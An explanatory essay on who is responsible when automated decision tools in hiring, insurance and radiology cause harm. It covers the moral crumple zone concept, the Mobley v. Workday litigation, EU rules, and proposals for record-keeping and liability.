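The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the blame fell on them, although the design of the automation had given them little practice for that situation.

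Rite Aid's shop staff were in a similar position. A shopper they wrongly told to leave would naturally blame the employee, although the company had set the threshold for a match and given staff few ways to check one.

Some reviewers share responsibility for the decisions they sign. Cigna's medical directors did not write the list of codes or the monthly speed scorecards, but a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds knows that nobody has read the files. Doctors also have a professional duty to use their own judgement, so they could have declined to sign. They should answer for signing, though the managers who set the pace bear more responsibility.

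A tool can also shift blame away from the reviewer. Albright argued that releases rose in Kentucky because a recommendation let judges share the blame with whoever designed it. Unless someone settles in advance who answers for what, a tool may leave the reviewer with too much or too little of the blame.

A fairer rule is to hold people responsible for a result if they could have changed it and either knew it was likely to be wrong or could reasonably have found out.

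| Party | What they control | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the score, the default settings and the instructions | How accurate the score is across all customers |
| Deployer | Whether to use the tool, on whom, and what appeal to offer | What happened to its own applicants, patients or customers |
| Manager | The threshold, the staffing and the targets | Caseloads, override rates and complaints |
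| Reviewer | The individual case, given enough time | The facts in the file |

The manager and the reviewer usually work for the deployer, so an outsider would normally sue the company. Separating their responsibilities is still useful, because otherwise the company could respond to every complaint by disciplining a reviewer without changing the staffing.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on a developer's responsibility began with Derek Mobley's job search. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and had worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large American supplier of human-resources systems, and he says he was rejected every time. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour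 later. He says Hewlett Packard Enterprise also turned him down for a job that matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* quotes his reaction to another email, which arrived on a weekend night: "I started thinking, this is not a human."

In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. He alleged that the software was trained on biased data and used personality tests on which people with depression were likely to do worse. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that these laws did not apply to it. A spokesperson later told the trade publication ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". The company also says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

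In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. In July she allowed the main claims to go ahead. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

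Lin gave an example of a vendor that would not be an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet vendor is not responsible, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out people who attended historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. The vendor in this example has all the knowledge and most of the control, so it should answer for the result under both principles.

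Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated intentionally. She also dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She let the claim of adverse impact proceed. Judges have to accept a complaint's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling established that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday is.

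In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could choose to join the age claim. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Workday objected that it doesn't recommend candidates, since its software cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation. It added that employers use the features differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications and rejection rates. Lin answered that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday took part in the practice, that the group included only people whose employers had used the AI features, and that applicants don't have to be identical. The standard at this first stage is easy to meet, and Lin said the differences could matter later.

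Workday told the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) gives 1.1 billion as the number of applications processed. Neither description shows how many of them the AI features had scored. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the lawsuit by October 2026.

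The case now covers three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement. Spotlight estimates how well an application fits the post, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new vacancies. The last two came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler settled several disputes over evidence in the lawsuit against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday may keep the data from its bias tests secret, because its lawyers selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday also doesn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged the two sides to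 work out a solution. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its hiring and the reports could show what it knew about gaps between groups.

In June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, including claims by people who live in other states. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued it could be liable only if its customer was. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court that makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs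 had added them without permission.

### What the plaintiffs have yet to prove

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. To win, the plaintiffs have to show a significant gap between groups and prove which practice caused it.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let them represent all the affected applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' expert analysis found that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and rejections of women more than 15, which are gaps too large to plausibly be due to chance.

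However, the number of standard deviations grows with the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. With 500,000 applicants in each of two groups and an overall selection rate of 5%, 18 standard deviations would correspond to selection rates of about 5.4% and 4.6%. The impact ratio would be 0.85, which passes the four-fifths guideline. The number of standard deviations doesn't show what caused the gap either, since recruiters' choices and applicants' qualifications also affect who gets through.

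In its reply on 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

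Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. This is the right comparison, but the evidence is weak because most job applications end in rejection or silence, so applicants' accounts would look much the same even if the software had a strong effect. A better test would be whether the gap between groups of applicants widened at employers after they switched a feature on, compared with employers that left it off over the same period.

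The fast rejections are weaker evidence than they look, because a knock-out question can also produce them. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, says some employers wrongly told her she did not meet the minimum requirements for jobs. If an employer's own knock-out question rejected her, Workday would be in much the same position as a company that sells spreadsheet software.

Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few are likely to, because one person's rejections prove little.

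### Whether the "agent" theory will last

Chang's essay, published in the *Stanford Law Review Online* in September 2026, discusses a different threat to the case. In June 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts should no longer defer to government agencies when a statute is ambiguous. The EEOC had backed Mobley's theory in court, but it withdrew its guidance on hiring software in January 2025, and an executive order that April made adverse-impact cases a low priority for agencies. Lin's ruling could be overturned if it depended on the EEOC's reading of the law.

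Chang argues it doesn't. Lin relied on the words "any agent" in the statute, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that undefined legal terms generally keep their common-law meaning. In common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

Control is the difficult part because an employer cannot see how the software reaches its scores. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch features off, change the settings, audit or overrule the results, or end the contract.

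On its own, that argument would also apply to the owner of a spreadsheet program, who can do most of those things. The answer therefore depends on Chang's second test, how much weight the software's output has in the decision. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters could reject its recommendations but almost never do, and as only the supplier of a tool if they treat the recommendations as one input among several. This is close to asking whether the output is a de facto decision but, like the override rate, it doesn't show whether recruiters are deferring to the software or agreeing with it.

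The theory has survived so far. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the end of deference meant the federal age law no longer protected job applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). But these are rulings by one trial judge, and the appeals court above her has yet to decide. That court held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents, and Workday says the same reasoning protects vendors. Lin thought the 1993 case was about sparing individuals with limited resources.

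If it sides with Workday, state law may still make vendors liable as agents. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have defined an agent to include anyone who carries out an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated system. Chang presents the agreement between Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as evidence that the theory is sound, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the lawyers represent one side and the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling.

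In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, applicants are suing a developer whose software recommends candidates to recruiters. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar Californian law rather than agency law, so the case should help to settle whether a vendor's score counts as a report that applicants have a right to see. Chang also notes that agency law cannot make a model's publisher liable when an employer downloads a free, openly published model and runs it alone. The publisher has not agreed to act for anyone, so only the employer is liable.

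### Duties, defects, contracts and orders

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system in advance between its developer, which the Act calls the *provider*, and its deployer. The provider must test the system, design it for human oversight, build in automatic logs and write instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it takes on the provider's duties.

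This fits the principle of control and knowledge well. But the duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act itself doesn't provide compensation for people harmed by a tool.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage from defective products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

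The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient could therefore claim for an injury if defective software failed to flag an urgent scan, though one missed scan would not prove a defect, since every such tool misses some. A rejected applicant or a customer with a frozen account could not use the directive to claim for lost income.

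Contracts can move the cost from one company to another through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, for example if an applicant sues. Chang thinks this answers the worry about who pays, because the law can hold the vendor liable and let it negotiate with its customers. Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to check their contracts for indemnities, warranties and the right to audit the software. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the vendor's. An indemnity also doesn't help the applicant if neither company kept records.

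Regulators can act without anyone having to sue, and can order changes as well as payments. The FTC's order against Rite Aid covers the pictures, testing and records behind the false matches. The disadvantage is delay, since Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition three years before the order. Both that order and the Dutch fine against Uber targeted the deployer, which the customer or driver could already identify.

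### Who should answer for what

The four uses need different answers because control lies in different places.

When an AI tool sets the order in which radiologists read scans, the hospital should answer for how long patients wait, through the manager who sets staffing and the maximum wait. A low place in the queue does serious harm only when there are too few radiologists, and the developer cannot know how busy a department is. The developer should answer if the software misses a larger share of urgent scans than its label states. Radiologists should answer for the scans they have opened, but not for those still waiting.

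**The threshold for a flag.** The manager who chooses the threshold should also answer for what staff do when the tool flags a case, because the right setting depends on that response. If a shop keeps the developer's default setting, the developer should share responsibility for that choice. A shop assistant who ignores an obvious mismatch between two photographs has some responsibility, provided the company has trained them and given them time to look.

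The employer should answer for a hiring filter's cut-off, even if the cut-off exists only because a recruiter stops reading after 50 applications. The developer should answer for unjustified gaps between groups in the scores, because it chose the training data and may be the only company with enough records, combined across employers, to reveal those gaps. An applicant should be able to bring a claim against either company. Mobley, who sued Workday, could not realistically have sued more than 100 employers separately to show a pattern when Workday was all they had in common.

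When an insurer refuses a claim, it should answer to the patient even if a doctor signed the refusal, because the insurer chose the software, the doctor's caseload and the information on the doctor's screen. A doctor who signs without reading the file should answer to the medical licensing board. If the doctor read the file and made an honest mistake, the insurer should correct the refusal and the doctor should not face a penalty.

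Insurers have not shown that they are ready to answer for the results of their AI tools. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 survey by American insurance regulators. Of the large health insurers surveyed in 16 states, 84% used AI for some purpose, 37% for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims. Many did not document how accurate their models were or test them for bias. Fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used AI. Federal rules set some standards for Medicare Advantage plans but do not require plans to have a process for meeting them.

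One large insurer had about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues consider too many for meaningful oversight. But if each review took two working days, about nine people could review every tool once in a year. A large insurer could afford that, so the problem is more likely that it adopted the tools faster than it hired people to check them.

Mello and colleagues want insurers to examine most closely the tools that could wrongly suggest refusing a request. They would also make insurers formally attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. For complex requests, a medical professional would assess the file without an AI tool having first summarised it and recommended a refusal. Reviewers would then no longer see only the facts the software selected, but reviews would be slower. The attestation could become as empty as the signatures on Cigna's refusals unless a regulator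 can check the records behind it.

### The records each party should keep

Each party should have to keep the evidence that only it can produce. If a record is missing, a court should be able to assume it would have counted against whoever failed to keep it.

| Stage | Deployer's record | Developer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Order of a queue | Arrival time, score and reading time of every case, with waits for flagged and unflagged cases listed separately | Share of urgent cases missed, for each software version |
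| Threshold of a flag | Who set the threshold, when and why, and the outcome of every alert | Error rates at each threshold, and the default setting |
| Cut-off of a filter | Features in use, each applicant's score, who wrote any knock-out question, and whether anyone opened the application | Scores by group for each post, combined across customers |
| Signing of a refusal | The output, the files the doctor opened and for how long, the doctor's own reason, and the caseload and targets that day | What the tool predicts, and which facts about a patient it lacks |

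The record should include the doctor's caseload and targets beside the signature, to protect the doctor. If an insurer allowed two minutes for each file, the record would show that a manager made a careful review impossible. Insurers should not use these records to rank doctors by speed, which could recreate the pressure that Cigna's doctors faced.

The last cell of the table matters because software often lacks a decisive fact. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* gives the example of tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. These tools rarely have data on whether anyone at home can help. If the developer discloses this, the insurer's doctor knows to ask about help at home.

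The records also have to be kept for years. The classes that Mobley's lawyers propose cover six years of applications, so a company that kept records only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted most of the evidence. California's employment rules require four years. Beeler protected Workday's bias tests from disclosure partly because the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. If a law required developers to file basic results by group, those results would be harder to keep secret, and the developers' lawyers could still run private tests.

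Mello says insurers complain of unfair treatment but "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims". A duty to keep records would help a careful insurer as much as a patient, because the insurer could prove that its doctors had read the files.

### Four objections

**Small deployers cannot inspect the tools they buy.** A firm with 30 employees has no one who can examine a ranking model, and the vendor would not show it the code. But in about two and a half hours the firm can read 50 applications that the software ranked low, and it can keep a list of the features it switched on in minutes. The developer would be responsible for checking for gaps between groups. If a small firm follows the instructions and keeps its records, it should be able to recover from the developer whatever it pays out because of a faulty score. In the United States, the federal race and disability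 laws in Mobley's case already exempt employers with fewer than 15 employees, and the age law exempts those with fewer than 20.

Vendors cannot see how customers use their tools. Beeler's ruling supports this, because Workday had no right to demand its customers' applicant data. This is also a serious problem for Chang's test, under which a vendor's liability could depend on whether its customers' recruiters read the applications. But vendors write the contracts, and could require customers to report totals without names, such as how many applications in each score band a recruiter opened. Vendors can also foresee the uses they advertise. Mobley's complaint quotes Workday's website as offering to cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. If a customer breaks the instructions or hides how it uses the tool, the customer should bear the loss.

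Dividing every loss between everyone involved can leave no one with enough reason to prevent it. Suppose wrongful refusals cost patients $300,000 a year, and a better review process costing $150,000 would prevent them. If the insurer, the developer and a claims contractor each expect to pay a third of the loss, none of them will spend $150,000 to save $100,000. They could agree to share the cost, but each has a reason to wait for the others. If the insurer owes patients the whole amount, it saves $150,000 by fixing the process, and it can still recover money from the developer if the fault was in the score. Making the insurer fully liable protects patients only while it can pay, so the rule works best for companies with reserves or insurance.

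Strict liability, which means having to pay for harm without having been at fault, deters the use of helpful tools. In the radiology example, the software spared 90 of every 100 urgent patients a 40-minute wait and delayed the other ten by ten minutes. A hospital that had to compensate those ten, and got no credit for the 90, might stop using the software and leave patients worse off overall. When a tool orders a queue, the hospital should therefore be liable only if it was careless, for example if it never measured how long unflagged patients waited.

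Refusals are different because an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps money it owed the patient. Making it pay the claim and the cost of the delay takes away nothing it was entitled to, so that payment should not depend on fault. Further damages should depend on fault, and the records would be the main evidence. Under this rule, insurers would have little reason to abandon software that speeds up correct approvals, but they would lose most of the benefit of software that saves money mainly through wrongful refusals.
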